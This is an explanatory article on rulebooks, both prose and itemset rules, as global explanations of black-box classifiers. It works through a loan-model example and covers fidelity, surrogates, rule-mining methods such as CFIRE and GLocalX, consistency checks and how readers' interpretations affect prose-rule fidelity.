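# Natural-language rulebooks as global explanations of classifiers

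## Classifiers, explanations and rulebooks

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" and "not spam" or "loan approved" and "loan refused". Many classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow, and the people who run them, audit them or are affected by their decisions often want a shorter account of how a classifier chooses labels. A prose rulebook is one such account, a handful of rules in ordinary language that its author offers as a description of the classifier's decisions on all its inputs.

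Researchers usually write the classifier as a function f, so that f(x) is the label for an input x. The input may be a row of tabular data, with an entry in every column. Each column holds one feature, a recorded property such as age or income. The input may also be running text, which has no columns. A hospital discharge summary can describe a patient's unstable cancer in many ways, and nobody has listed in advance the properties that a classifier might pick up from it.

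A black box is a model whose workings people cannot see or follow, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says may be because its owner keeps the function secret or because the function is too complicated for a human to comprehend. COMPAS, a score that the US justice system uses in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is a trade secret. Large language models are black boxes because of their complexity, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, still count them as such in general. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, describe the harder version of the problem, in which the analyst knows neither the training data nor the model's internals and can observe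 only its decisions. It also matters a good deal whether the analyst can submit new cases at will or has only a fixed sample of old ones.

### The loan model

Suppose that a bank uses a classifier to decide on loan applications. Out of 1,000 applicants it refuses 200 and approves the other 800. Each application is a row with four features: the applicant's income, their debt as a share of that income, the age of their account at the bank, and whether they have a guarantor, meaning someone who has promised to repay if they do not. The staff cannot follow the model's calculations, but they can enter any application, real or made up, and read off the decision. One of them studies the model for a while and writes this:

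> It refuses people with little income and heavy debts, and new customers without a guarantor. It approves everyone else.

This text contains two rules for refusing and a default, the label that applies when no rule does. Each rule requires two conditions, so the rule about income and debts does not cover a person with little income and light debts. The text gives no numbers, whereas an itemset rule over the same columns would give exact ranges, such as income below one stated figure and debt above another. The reader, whether a person or a language model, has to decide what counts as little, heavy or new.

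### Local and global explanations

The staff member's text is a global explanation because it covers every applicant, whereas a local explanation covers one decision. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call a model globally interpretable when a person can follow its whole logic to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when the person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. Participants in the user study for *GnnXemplar* (2025), a method for explaining in words how a model classifies the nodes of a network, read that local methods give one explanation per node and global methods give one per class of nodes.

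A good local explanation can be a poor global one. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) illustrates this with a loan example. A model refuses an applicant whose debts are low but whose income is below its threshold. Income is enough to explain this decision, because the model will probably reach the same decision on anyone else with the same income. The paper scores a set of features K by the probability that f(z) = f(x), where f is the model, x is the applicant in question and z is a random applicant with the same values as x on every feature in K. The global version also draws x at random, which averages the local score over all applicants. Income alone may then score badly, since the decision for many applicants depends on both income and debt. Together, the two features sort applicants into groups, such as high income with low debt, that the model treats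 consistently.

A set K identifies which columns settle the decision, but not which way the decision goes. A rulebook has to do both, which makes it more like a surrogate, a simpler model or set of rules built to reproduce another model's outputs. In *Annexe 3*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes surrogates as understandable proxies for an opaque system, often decision trees or lists of rules, built from the dataset and the system's own predictions. The bank's two sentences can also act as a surrogate, since a reader given them and an application can return "approve" or "refuse".

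### Fidelity and accuracy

Researchers can score a rulebook's labels for accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, such as whether a loan applicant would in fact have repaid, while fidelity is agreement with the black-box model. Guidotti and colleagues note that researchers measure fidelity with the same scores as accuracy, but with the black box's output in place of the right answer. In a small demonstration, *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) lays a grid of points across the range of the data, collects the black box's prediction at each point and grades the surrogate against those predictions. The grid points are artificial, and they need no true labels because the predictions take their place.

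The two scores can differ for a single applicant. Suppose the loan model refuses a new customer who has no guarantor but would have repaid the loan in full. The model has made a mistake, but the rulebook also yields a refusal, so it describes the model's decision correctly. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between decision accuracy and explanation accuracy: an explanation can be right or wrong about how a system reached its output, whether or not the output was correct.

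Over a whole dataset, extracted rules can also be more accurate than the classifier they are meant to explain, yet often disagree with it. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. On one test set, a collection of annotated texts for content moderation called OpenAIMod, the rules extracted from LlamaGuard matched the annotations about six percentage points more often than LlamaGuard did. However, they gave the same verdict as LlamaGuard on only 57 per cent of the texts, when tossing a coin would have given 50. The rules might therefore be preferable as a harm detector, but they explain little about how LlamaGuard decides.

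### Describing, instructing and being the classifier

The same rulebook can be a description, an instruction or part of a classifier, depending on its purpose. The bank's text is a description if its author wrote it to record what an existing model does. It is an instruction if the bank puts it in a language model's prompt and tells the model to decide accordingly. If a clerk applies it by hand and treats the result as the bank's decision, the text and the clerk's reading of it together are the classifier.

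The difference shows when a decision conflicts with the text. Suppose an applicant with little income and heavy debts gets a loan, contrary to the text. If the text is a description, it is wrong. If it is an instruction, the model has failed to follow it. If it is the classifier, there is no second model, and the clerk has misapplied the rules.

Rudin argues that people should build models of this last kind for important decisions. One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule model, produced by the CORELS algorithm, that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes and predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Those rules are faithful to the model because they are the model. Rudin adds that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, so the original would be unnecessary. This is a strong argument about what to build, but it is less help to someone who has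 to deal with a secret score or a large language model already in use and still needs a description of it.

An instruction is a poor substitute for a rulebook because it records only what a classifier's designers wanted. The judges that Gajcin and colleagues studied work from broad criteria such as "harmfulness", and a person who knew only the criterion could not predict all of a judge's verdicts. In one of their examples, a user asks how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, and the judge labels the question harmful. Their method traces the verdict to concepts such as "cutting off heads", which outweighed the culinary context. A rulebook describing this judge would need to cover cases like this.

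The same text can move from one role to another. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, had language models draft prose rules from labelled documents and kept a small set that classified well. One rule for predicting hospital readmission, for example, applies when a cancer patient goes home while the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment, with an exception for stable patients who have not started treatment. At this stage, the rules and the language model that reads them are the classifier. Each rule either gives its label or abstains, and a default applies when all of them abstain. Zhou and colleagues then put the rulebook into the prompt of a larger "teacher" model as an instruction, and trained a small "student" model on the teacher's reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded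 correct labels then took the student beyond the rules.

The trained student classifies without access to the rulebook. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless offer the rulebook as a global explanation of the student, a role that requires evidence its earlier roles did not. They compared the student's labels with those of the rule-based classifier, and the two agreed on 85 to 90 per cent of test inputs across three tasks. On hospital readmission, they agreed on 87.1 per cent of inputs. Only the student was right on another 8.7 per cent, and only the rules were right on the remaining 4.2 per cent. Zhou and colleagues call the larger group "fixes", which is fair if the aim is to predict readmissions. But if the rulebook is meant to describe the student, both groups are errors in that description, totalling 12.9 per cent of inputs.

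The student's origins also do not guarantee that the description stays good. On a task about legal contracts, agreement fell from 89.9 to 84.6 per cent during the reinforcement learning. Such figures also need careful interpretation, because two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if they reach their labels in quite different ways.

### Matching labels and matching causes

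A description of a classifier implies that a reader who applies it will get the model's labels, and that the conditions in it are the ones the model responds to. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the other.

Rudin's main example of the gap is a dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A rule based on race could therefore be a fairly good match for a model that uses only those two features. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin says only that it may well not depend on race beyond these correlations. However COMPAS works, an explanation can give almost exactly the same predictions as a black box while using completely different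 features.

An older case shows why the difference between summarizing a program's results and describing how it works can matter to both sides of such a dispute. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program. Guidotti and colleagues recount that the program made no reference to ethnicity, yet it discriminated against ethnic minorities through surnames and places of birth. "It marks down applicants from ethnic minorities" would have been a true and important summary of its results, but a programmer who took it as a description of how the program worked would have looked for an ethnicity column that did not exist.

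The loan rulebook could fail in the same way. The model might not use the guarantor column at all, and instead refuse new customers whose debts pass a certain level. If new customers with heavier debts also tend to lack a guarantor, the rule about guarantors would still fit the refusals well, but a refused customer who followed it and found a guarantor would be refused again. The fit also depends on who applies, and could disappear if the bank began to attract new customers who had both heavy debts and guarantors. To check whether the model uses the guarantor entry, the staff could enter the same application twice, changing only that entry, and see whether the decision changes.

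Researchers often use the word "faithfulness" for both claims, which makes them easy to confuse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and contrasts it with plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss what influenced the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that, for local explanations, two measures may give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output, so the choice of measure partly decides which explanation counts as faithful.

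A rulebook can be useful even if all anyone has shown is that its labels match the classifier's. A bank may need nothing more to estimate how many of next month's applicants its model will refuse, provided the applicants stay much the same. Rudin would call such a text a "summary of predictions" and reserve "explanation" for something stronger. The bank's two sentences would be useful either way, but a refused applicant or a regulator would rely on a summary differently from an explanation. What must someone show before those sentences count as an explanation of the loan model?

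## Itemset rules over tabular features

The bank's two sentences become easier to test once someone replaces "little", "heavy" and "new" with numbers. Suppose the staff member settles on two rules for refusing a loan:

- Rule A: income under £20,000 and debt over 40 per cent of income.
- Rule B: account under a year old and no guarantor.

Both of the bank's rules are itemset rules. The terms come from association rule mining, which searches tables for values that tend to occur together. An item is a statement about one column, such as "no guarantor" or "income under £20,000", and an itemset is a set of items that must all be true of the same row. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, write each item as a feature, an operator and a value, for example (income, <, 20,000), which is all a program needs to test it. An itemset rule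 attaches a label to an itemset, and in both of the bank's rules the label is "refuse".

### Support, coverage and confidence

Rule A covers 150 of the 1,000 applicants, and the model refuses 135 of those. Rule B covers 80, and the model refuses 60 of those. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet a rule's condition, so it is 15 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B.

Support is the share of rows that contain every item in an itemset. For rules, Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, follow the usual convention and count the label as one more item. The support of rule A is then 13.5 per cent, the share of applicants who meet its condition and whom the model refuses. The support of rule B is 6 per cent. Confidence is support divided by coverage:

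- Rule A: 13.5 / 15 = 90 per cent.
- Rule B: 6 / 8 = 75 per cent.

The labels in these sums are the model's decisions, not repayment records.

Moradi and Samwald define "confidence" differently, as an itemset's frequency within a class divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. Rule A's condition holds for 67.5 per cent of refused applicants (135 of 200) and 15 per cent of all applicants, which gives a score of 4.5. This means the model refuses people who meet the condition 4.5 times as often as it refuses applicants in general. Data miners usually call this ratio lift, and it is not comparable with the percentages above.

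### Decision sets, decision lists and the default

A decision set is an unordered collection of rules. A decision list puts its rules in sequence and uses the first one that applies. Either kind needs a default for cases that no rule covers. The bank's default is approval, so its rules become "refuse if A or B, else approve".

How often does this match the model? The answer depends on the overlap. Thirty applicants meet both conditions, and the model refuses all 30. Taking them out of each rule's total sorts the applicants into separate groups:

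| Conditions met | Applicants | Model refuses | Model approves | Label from the rules | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 120 | 105 | 15 | refuse | 105 |
| B only | 50 | 30 | 20 | refuse | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 0 | refuse | 30 |
| Neither | 800 | 35 | 765 | approve | 765 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | | 930 |

The figures for "neither" follow by subtraction. The model refuses 200 people, of whom 105 + 30 + 30 = 165 meet at least one condition, which leaves 35. The rules therefore match the model on 165 refusals and 765 approvals, which is 930 of 1,000 applicants, or 93 per cent fidelity. Approving everyone would match the model on 800 applicants, so the fidelity figure needs a correction for chance and an allowance for sampling error before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

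The 70 mismatches are 35 people whom the rules refuse but the model approves, and 35 whom the model refuses although neither rule applies. The two groups are the same size, so the rules and the model each refuse 200 people, and a manager who compared only these totals would not find the mismatches.

The order of rules affects how to read each one, even when it changes no labels. In a list with A first, rule B decides only the 50 applicants whom A has not caught, and the model refuses 30 of those, or 60 per cent. Someone who reads "75 per cent" beside rule B would overestimate how often it is right in the list. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that each condition in a list implicitly includes the negation of all the conditions above it, which becomes impractical to follow in a long list.

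### When two rules disagree

Rules A and B cannot conflict, because both lead to refusal. Some methods deliberately avoid conflicts by writing rules for only one of two classes. Yang and van Leeuwen note that this makes the description of the other class clumsier. The bank's approved applicants have an income of at least £20,000 or debts of at most 40 per cent, and also have an account at least a year old or a guarantor. A description like this is readable with two rules but would not be with thirty.

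Suppose the staff add a rule that approves everyone with a guarantor. An applicant with an income of £15,000, debts of half that amount and a guarantor meets the conditions of both rule A and the new rule. A decision list applies whichever rule comes first. A decision set has no order, so the program needs a tie-break, and many methods use the competing rule with the best accuracy or similar score.

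Yang and van Leeuwen object that such a ranking reintroduces an order among the rules without showing it. The guarantor rule would carry an extra clause, "unless a better-scoring rule also applies", which readers could not work out from the printed text. They propose giving each rule a probability and pooling the rules that overlap, so that no rule depends on a hidden ranking. An applicant who meets both A and B would get the refusal rate among everyone who meets A or B, which is 165 out of 200, or 82.5 per cent. The pooled figure can still be wrong for applicants who meet both, all of whom the loan model refuses. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that overlaps between rules with dissimilar probabilities worsen the fit, so their learning procedure favours overlapping rules with similar probabilities.

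### Finding the rules

The staff member wrote two rules by hand, but a program has to search for rules among the possible itemsets. Suppose the bank divides income and debt into five ranges each and account age into four, and records guarantor as yes or no. Each column can take any of its values or be left out of the condition, so there are 6 × 6 × 5 × 3 − 1 = 539 possible itemsets, excluding the empty one. Twenty columns with five ranges each would give about 3.7 quadrillion. Karabulut and colleagues use the term "rule explosion" for the large number of rules that classical mining produces from so many possibilities.

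An early response was to mine only the frequent itemsets and then choose a few. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) describes BETA, which chooses them by rewarding coverage and agreement with the black box, and penalizing overlap and length. BETA reached about 85 per cent agreement with a neural network that classed some 33,000 people as depressed or healthy from their records. In a study, 33 participants answered questions about the network's behaviour correctly 94.5 per cent of the time with BETA's rules and 83.7 per cent with a decision list, and they were more than twice as fast with BETA's rules. This fits the complaint about lists, but the two methods had also learned different rules, so order may not fully explain the difference.

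Moradi and Samwald objected to filtering itemsets by frequency first. If the loan model rejected all five applicants with some rare combination of features, a miner with a support threshold of 1 per cent would discard the pattern. Their method keeps itemsets that are strongly associated with a class, even if they are uncommon.

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts from local explanations, one rule for each of many individual decisions, and merges them in pairs. When two rules give the same label, the merge relaxes their conditions, so "over 50 and an office clerk" and "over 40", both leading to denial, become "over 40". When the labels differ, it trims the less faithful rule to reduce the overlap. To imitate a neural network on Adult, a dataset about who earns more than $50,000, GLocalX needed five rules for a fidelity of 91.2 per cent, while a decision tree needed 1,068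 for 91.7. On the COMPAS data, the smaller rule set lost more fidelity, with three rules reaching 75.9 per cent and a competitor's 69 rules reaching 82.1.

Pooling the local rules without merging them worked poorly. For another COMPAS model, a random forest, all 1,515 local rules together matched 65.8 per cent of the model's decisions, while six merged rules matched 87.0 per cent.

### CFIRE step by step

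*CFIRE* (Closed Frequent Itemset Rules from Explanations; Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) also builds on local explanations, but uses them only to find which columns matter together. On the loan model, the method would work as follows.

1. A local explainer scores each column for each applicant in a sample, according to how much that column contributed to the model's decision. CFIRE can work with any explainer that does this. The experiments used three common ones, KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients.
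2. A threshold turns the scores into a set of important columns. One refused applicant might yield {income, debt} and another {account age, guarantor}. The items at this stage are names of columns, without values.
3. For each label, CFIRE collects the closed frequent itemsets among these sets. A set of columns is frequent if it appears in at least a chosen share of the explanations, which was 1 per cent in the experiments. It is closed if adding any further column would lose some of those explanations.
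4. For each closed set, CFIRE returns to the applicants' actual values and uses small decision trees to separate the refused from the approved. It then draws the tightest possible box around each resulting group. A box over income and debt is an itemset rule with a lower and an upper limit on both.
5. A greedy search picks boxes that together cover the sample, at each turn taking the one that adds most. Finding the smallest consistent set of boxes is NP-complete, so the search settles for a reasonably small one.

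Closedness removes a lot of repetition. If every explanation that includes income also includes debt, then {income} alone is not closed, and CFIRE keeps only the larger set. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with six explanations over five columns, a to e: bce, abde, abde, abce, abcde and bcd. With a threshold of one half, 19 sets are frequent. One of these, bde, is not closed because all three explanations that contain it also contain a, whereas abde is closed. Only seven of the 19 sets are closed, and they are enough to reconstruct the rest. Earlier methods that mined all frequent sets had to cap the size of the sets, and Müller and colleagues found that such caps led to overly general rules.

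Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 benchmark datasets, with 50 neural networks for each, because networks that perform equally well can reach their decisions differently. They compared the rules with the networks' predictions on held-out data. They reported precision, which measures how often the rules match the network when they apply, and F1, which also falls when inputs go uncovered, rather than fidelity over all inputs. Average F1 was above 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets. It ranged from 0.96 on a breast cancer dataset down to 0.41 on the autouniv dataset, where about 25 boxes were still not enough to describe the networks well. The average number of boxes ranged from 3.3 to 34.5 and was below ten on half the datasets. On the diggle dataset, precision was 0.99 but F1 was only 0.85, which suggests that the rules were nearly always right when they applied but left a fair number of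 inputs without a label.

CFIRE produced at least one rule for every class and beat chance overall for 687 of the 700 networks. Anchors, an established method that writes a rule for one decision at a time, did so for 136 networks when limited to the same number of rules and for 635 without a limit. Without the limit, Anchors sometimes had a higher F1 than CFIRE, but its rulebooks were much longer. On heloc, a home-loan dataset, it averaged 68 rules and an F1 of 0.89, compared with 14 rules and an F1 of 0.86 for CFIRE.

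Rules can easily conflict, as they do for one network that predicts whether people gave blood in a certain period. The "No" rule applies if the total amount a person has given is between 250 and 4,250. The "Yes" rule applies if the total is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the person last gave blood between one and four months ago. Both rules apply to someone who has given 2,000 in total and last gave three months ago. CFIRE then uses the more accurate rule, but readers can't tell which one that is from the rules alone.

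Changing the local explainer also changed the rules. With LIME, the rules for a blood-donation network used amount and recency. With Integrated Gradients, the rules for the same network also used the time since the first donation, and recency moved from the "yes" rule to the "no" rule. The two versions had F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895. When versions disagree like this, CFIRE keeps the one that fits the sample best, which is sensible if the aim is to predict the network's labels, but a difference of 0.004 is hardly evidence about which columns the network responds to.

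The same group has since tried to remove the mismatches altogether. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) keep a growing record of a model's decisions and repair the boxes whenever a new decision contradicts them. After 4,177 records of abalone, a shellfish, and 187 repairs, 20 boxes agreed with every recorded decision. The boxes are hard to use separately from the model, because LIME has to analyse the model's decision on each new animal before anyone knows which boxes to consult. They are also not guaranteed to match decisions that are not yet on record.

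### What exact conditions buy

Two programmers who apply rule A will select the same 150 applicants, provided they agree on details such as how to treat missing entries. Neither has to decide whether £19,500 is a low income. If the rules and the model disagree about an applicant, the mismatch comes from the rules, not from how someone applied them. Anyone can also rerun the calculation next year and attribute a change in fidelity to the model or the applicants.

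An auditor can also check one rule without the others. Rule A assigns one label to 150 people, so the auditor can list the 15 whom the model approved and look for what they have in common. If most of them have guarantors, the staff know to add a condition about guarantors. This works because A and B are unordered and lead to the same label. In a decision list, only the first rule can be checked alone. A hidden tie-break causes the same problem wherever rules with different labels overlap.

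### Checking a rule on every possible input

The 30 applicants who meet both A and B suggest a third rule with all four conditions and a confidence of 100 per cent. This does not justify writing "the model always refuses such people", because that claim covers every possible applicant with a low income, a heavy debt, a new account and no guarantor, and the evidence covers only 30.

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, call a rule data-consistent if it has no exceptions in a given database, and globally consistent if it has none among all possible inputs. Checking data consistency takes one pass through the database. A naive check of global consistency has to try every combination of values in the columns that the rule leaves free. Their largest dataset, from the review site Yelp, has 34 columns, and a typical rule fixes about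 ten, leaving about 24 free. With only ten possible values in each, there would be about 10²⁴ inputs to test, which would take over 30 billion years at a million per second.

If a model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, a rule can be checked quickly by setting each free column to its most unfavourable value and seeing whether the label stays the same. For neural networks with several layers, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the check is co-NP-complete. The proof uses the fact that a network can encode any logical formula. Checking whether the network gives the same label when no column is fixed then amounts to checking whether the formula is always true, a standard hard problem. A single exception refutes a rule and is quick to verify, but a fast general method for proving that no exception exists would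 imply P = NP.

Finding the shortest rule that always holds for a given decision is harder still, as *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast general method can find certain minimal probabilistic explanations of neural networks or tree ensembles, even when the probabilities come from an observed dataset. These are worst-case results, and a particular small network may be easy to check.

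Published methods often fall short of global consistency. Geng and colleagues generated rules for 10,000 individual decisions by a decision tree on the Adult data. They then fixed the features in each rule and used a search program, GeCo, to look for an input that met the rule's condition but got the other label. GeCo found exceptions to 97.4 per cent of the rules from MinSetCover, a method that checks only the database, and to about 87 per cent of those from Anchors. The true rates could be higher, since GeCo sometimes misses exceptions. However, Anchors guarantees only that its rules hold with high probability, which a single exception does not contradict. The rules tested also explained single decisions, whereas a global rulebook with a stated confidence of 90 per cent already allows for exceptions.

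In the same paper, Geng and colleagues also built classifiers that were themselves single rules and tested whether each method could recover them. When the hidden rule had six parts, only 7.8 per cent of the rules from Anchors and 1.3 per cent of those from MinSetCover were free of exceptions. These failures are harder to excuse than the earlier ones because the right answer was known.

The authors' own method uses the exceptions to build rules. Suppose the loan model rejects an application but would approve it with a guarantor. Any rule that explains this rejection and always holds must mention the guarantor, since otherwise it would also cover the approved version. The program therefore starts with a candidate rule, searches for an exception, adds the changed features to the rule, and repeats until it finds no more exceptions. On the Adult data and a credit dataset, all the resulting rules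 passed the test. On Yelp, 16 to 23 per cent of the rules from the two versions of the method failed, which the authors attribute to GeCo's instability.

Merging can also lose the local rules' guarantee. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) starts with formally guaranteed explanations of how a model classifies single nodes in a network. The global rules derived from them have no such guarantee, although on one benchmark only 31 rules reached a fidelity of 99.9 per cent.

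### Cut points and columns

Rule A separates incomes of £19,999 and £20,001, but the loan model may not. The amount of debt the model accepts might rise gradually with income, or change abruptly at £21,500, and the staff member might have chosen £20,000 only for convenience. Moradi and Samwald leave the choice of boundaries to the user, who might, for example, divide weekly working hours into 31 to 45 and 46 to 60. A badly placed boundary groups together applicants whom the model classifies differently, which lowers the rule's confidence even if the rule uses the right columns.

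Limits taken from the data are also arbitrary, but in a different way. CFIRE's boxes end at the outermost examples in the sample. If the poorest refused applicant earned £6,000, the rule would start there, and someone with £5,000 would fall outside it. Müller and colleagues defend this because a finite sample gives no reason to extend a rule to infinity. That is fair, but few people at the bank would believe that the model is more likely to approve applicants who earn less than £6,000. Geng and colleagues' rules have a similar problem because their limits come from the single case being explained. If the true condition is "below 10" and the case has the value 3, the rule stops at 3.

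The choice of columns limits the rules more than the choice of cut points. Rule A can refer to debt as a share of income only because the table includes that ratio. If the table had only income and debt in pounds, the program would have to approximate the sloping boundary with many small boxes. If the table records only this year's income, no cut points can express "their income has recently fallen".

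Moradi and Samwald treat every word of running text as an item, so a rule can test whether a hospital summary contains "unstable". That rule would miss any paraphrase and wrongly include a summary that mentions an unstable chair.

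## Prose rules and the reader who applies them

A person looking for hospital summaries that describe an unstable patient would skip the one about the chair and catch most of the paraphrases. This is the main attraction of writing rules in prose. The drawback is that which summaries a rule covers also depends on how the reader understands "unstable", and readers may understand it differently.

The inputs that a prose rule covers depend on who reads it, whereas an itemset rule covers the same inputs for every reader. Let f be the classifier, and let g(R, r, x) be the label that reader r gives to input x under rulebook R. The fidelity of R as r reads it is the share of inputs for which g(R, r, x) = f(x). A fidelity figure for a prose rulebook is therefore incomplete without a specified reader. For example, Zhou and colleagues report 87.1 per cent agreement between their student model and its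 rulebook on hospital readmission, which compares the student with the rules as one language model reads them. A doctor applying the same rules could get a higher or lower figure.

### Two readings of "little income"

Suppose two of the bank's employees apply the prose rulebook to the same 1,000 applicants. Both give "heavy debts" and "new customers" the same meanings as rules A and B. The first employee also takes "little income" to mean under £20,000, as in rule A, and so matches the model on 930 applicants.

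The second employee draws the line at £25,000. This adds 60 refusals, all of them people who earn between £20,000 and £25,000, have heavy debts and fall outside rule B. (Both employees refuse anyone who meets rule B, so those applicants make no difference.) The model refuses only 6 of the 60 and approves the other 54. The second employee therefore gains 6 matches and loses 54:

930 + 6 − 54 = 882, or 88.2 per cent.

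The two employees disagree about 6 per cent of applicants, although neither has misread the text. Some people would call £24,000 a low income and others would not.

With only two labels, when two readers disagree about an applicant, exactly one of them matches the model. If they disagree about 60 applicants, they make at least 60 errors between them, so at least one of them makes 30 or more, and they cannot both have a fidelity above 97 per cent. In general, if two readers disagree on a share d of inputs, at least one has a fidelity of at most 1 − d/2. This limit holds whatever the model does, so the bank could calculate it before looking at any of the model's decisions.

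Two people can have equal fidelity and still read the rules differently. If the model had refused 30 of those 60 applicants, the two employees would have had the same score even though they disagreed about all 60.

### What else the reader has to decide

"Little income" refers to a familiar scale, so the only doubt is where to draw the line. "New customers" is unclear in a different way. Suppose a woman closed her account at the bank five years ago and opened another last month. She would count as new by the account-age column, but only a reader who knew that the phrase stood for that column could be sure of this. Similarly, if an applicant's father promised over the phone to repay the loan but signed nothing, the reader has to decide whether he is a guarantor. A numerical threshold would not settle either case, because the reader has to decide which facts the concept depends on.

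Rules can also conflict without any indication of which takes priority, as rule A did with the added rule that approves everyone with a guarantor. A program resolves such a conflict the same way every time, but a person reading prose can follow the first rule, the more specific one, or whatever seems sensible for a bank, and may do something else for the next applicant.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying a list of principles. Language models had written the lists to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The first method works out which answer each principle favours and takes a majority vote. The second gives the whole list to a language model and asks for a verdict. On average, the two methods chose the same answer only 73.4 per cent of the time, while random choices would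 agree half the time.

The language model matched people's choices 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can compensate for vague wording and apply criteria missing from the list. This may improve the score, but it weakens the list as an explanation because some of the accuracy comes from the model reading it. When they filtered the principles and rewrote weak ones using examples of where those principles had succeeded and failed, the two procedures agreed 78.4 per cent of the time and were almost equally accurate. They conclude that researchers should evaluate such a list together with whatever applies it. The notation g(R, r, x) expresses the same point about rulebooks.

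If the author leaves out a default, the reader has to supply one. Without the sentence "It approves everyone else", the bank's text would give no label to the 800 applicants who meet neither condition. A reader who assumed they were approved would match the model on 765 of those 800. A more cautious reader might label only the other 200 applicants and would match the model on 165, which is 82.5 per cent of the applicants labelled but only 16.5 per cent of all applicants.

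*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) gives the example of a school rule that students cannot use AI for their homework. If a student uses AI to quiz herself on course material, the rule does not prohibit this, but readers may also hesitate to say that the rule permits it. Dong and colleagues therefore ask readers both whether the rule prohibits the action and whether it permits it, and average the answers.

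Even accurate hedges make rules harder to apply. The sentence "It usually refuses new customers without a guarantor" would be true, since the model refuses 60 of the 80 such customers, but the reader still has to label all 80. A reader who refused everyone would match the model on 60. Another might take "usually" to mean that about a quarter should be approved and, not knowing which quarter, refuse three in four at random. On average, that reader would match 45 of the model's 60 refusals and 5 of its 20 approvals, or 50 decisions in all.

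"Despite" is more informative. A reader of "It approves people with a guarantor despite heavy debts" learns that debts count against an applicant and that a guarantor can outweigh them, but not how large the debts can be before a guarantor is no longer enough, or whether the same applies to someone with little income. The word is a standard part of some extracted rulebooks, including the BECAUSE and DESPITE rules of GloVE, which Gajcin and colleagues use on language-model judges.

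### Open texture

A longer text could remove many of these doubts, but legal philosophers have long argued that no wording removes all of them. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a child's electric car has only some of the features of the clear cases, and no firm convention decides whether the word applies. Hart calls this the open texture of language. He writes that a rule cannot "step forward to claim its own instances", so someone has to recognize them. Guidance on interpretation can reduce the uncertainty, but it also uses general words that people have to interpret.

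According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart thought that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by uncertain ones, whereas his critic Lon Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. Hart's view seems to fit the loan rulebook better. The two employees would both refuse someone with an income of £5,000 and enormous debts, and they agree on 94 per cent of applicants.

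Readers may also consider a rule's purpose. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants compared pairs of possible vehicles. Depending on the condition, they chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign or the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced their judgments of violations. Someone applying the bank's rulebook might similarly refuse an applicant because a prudent bank would, which would be a mistake if the model approves such applicants.

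In Hart's account of law, an official who faces an unforeseen case has to choose between competing interests, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite. But a person who uses a rulebook to predict a classifier can't make that choice. The loan model already has a decision for an applicant who earns £22,000, and a reader who predicts a different one is wrong about the model, even if their interpretation of the rule is reasonable.

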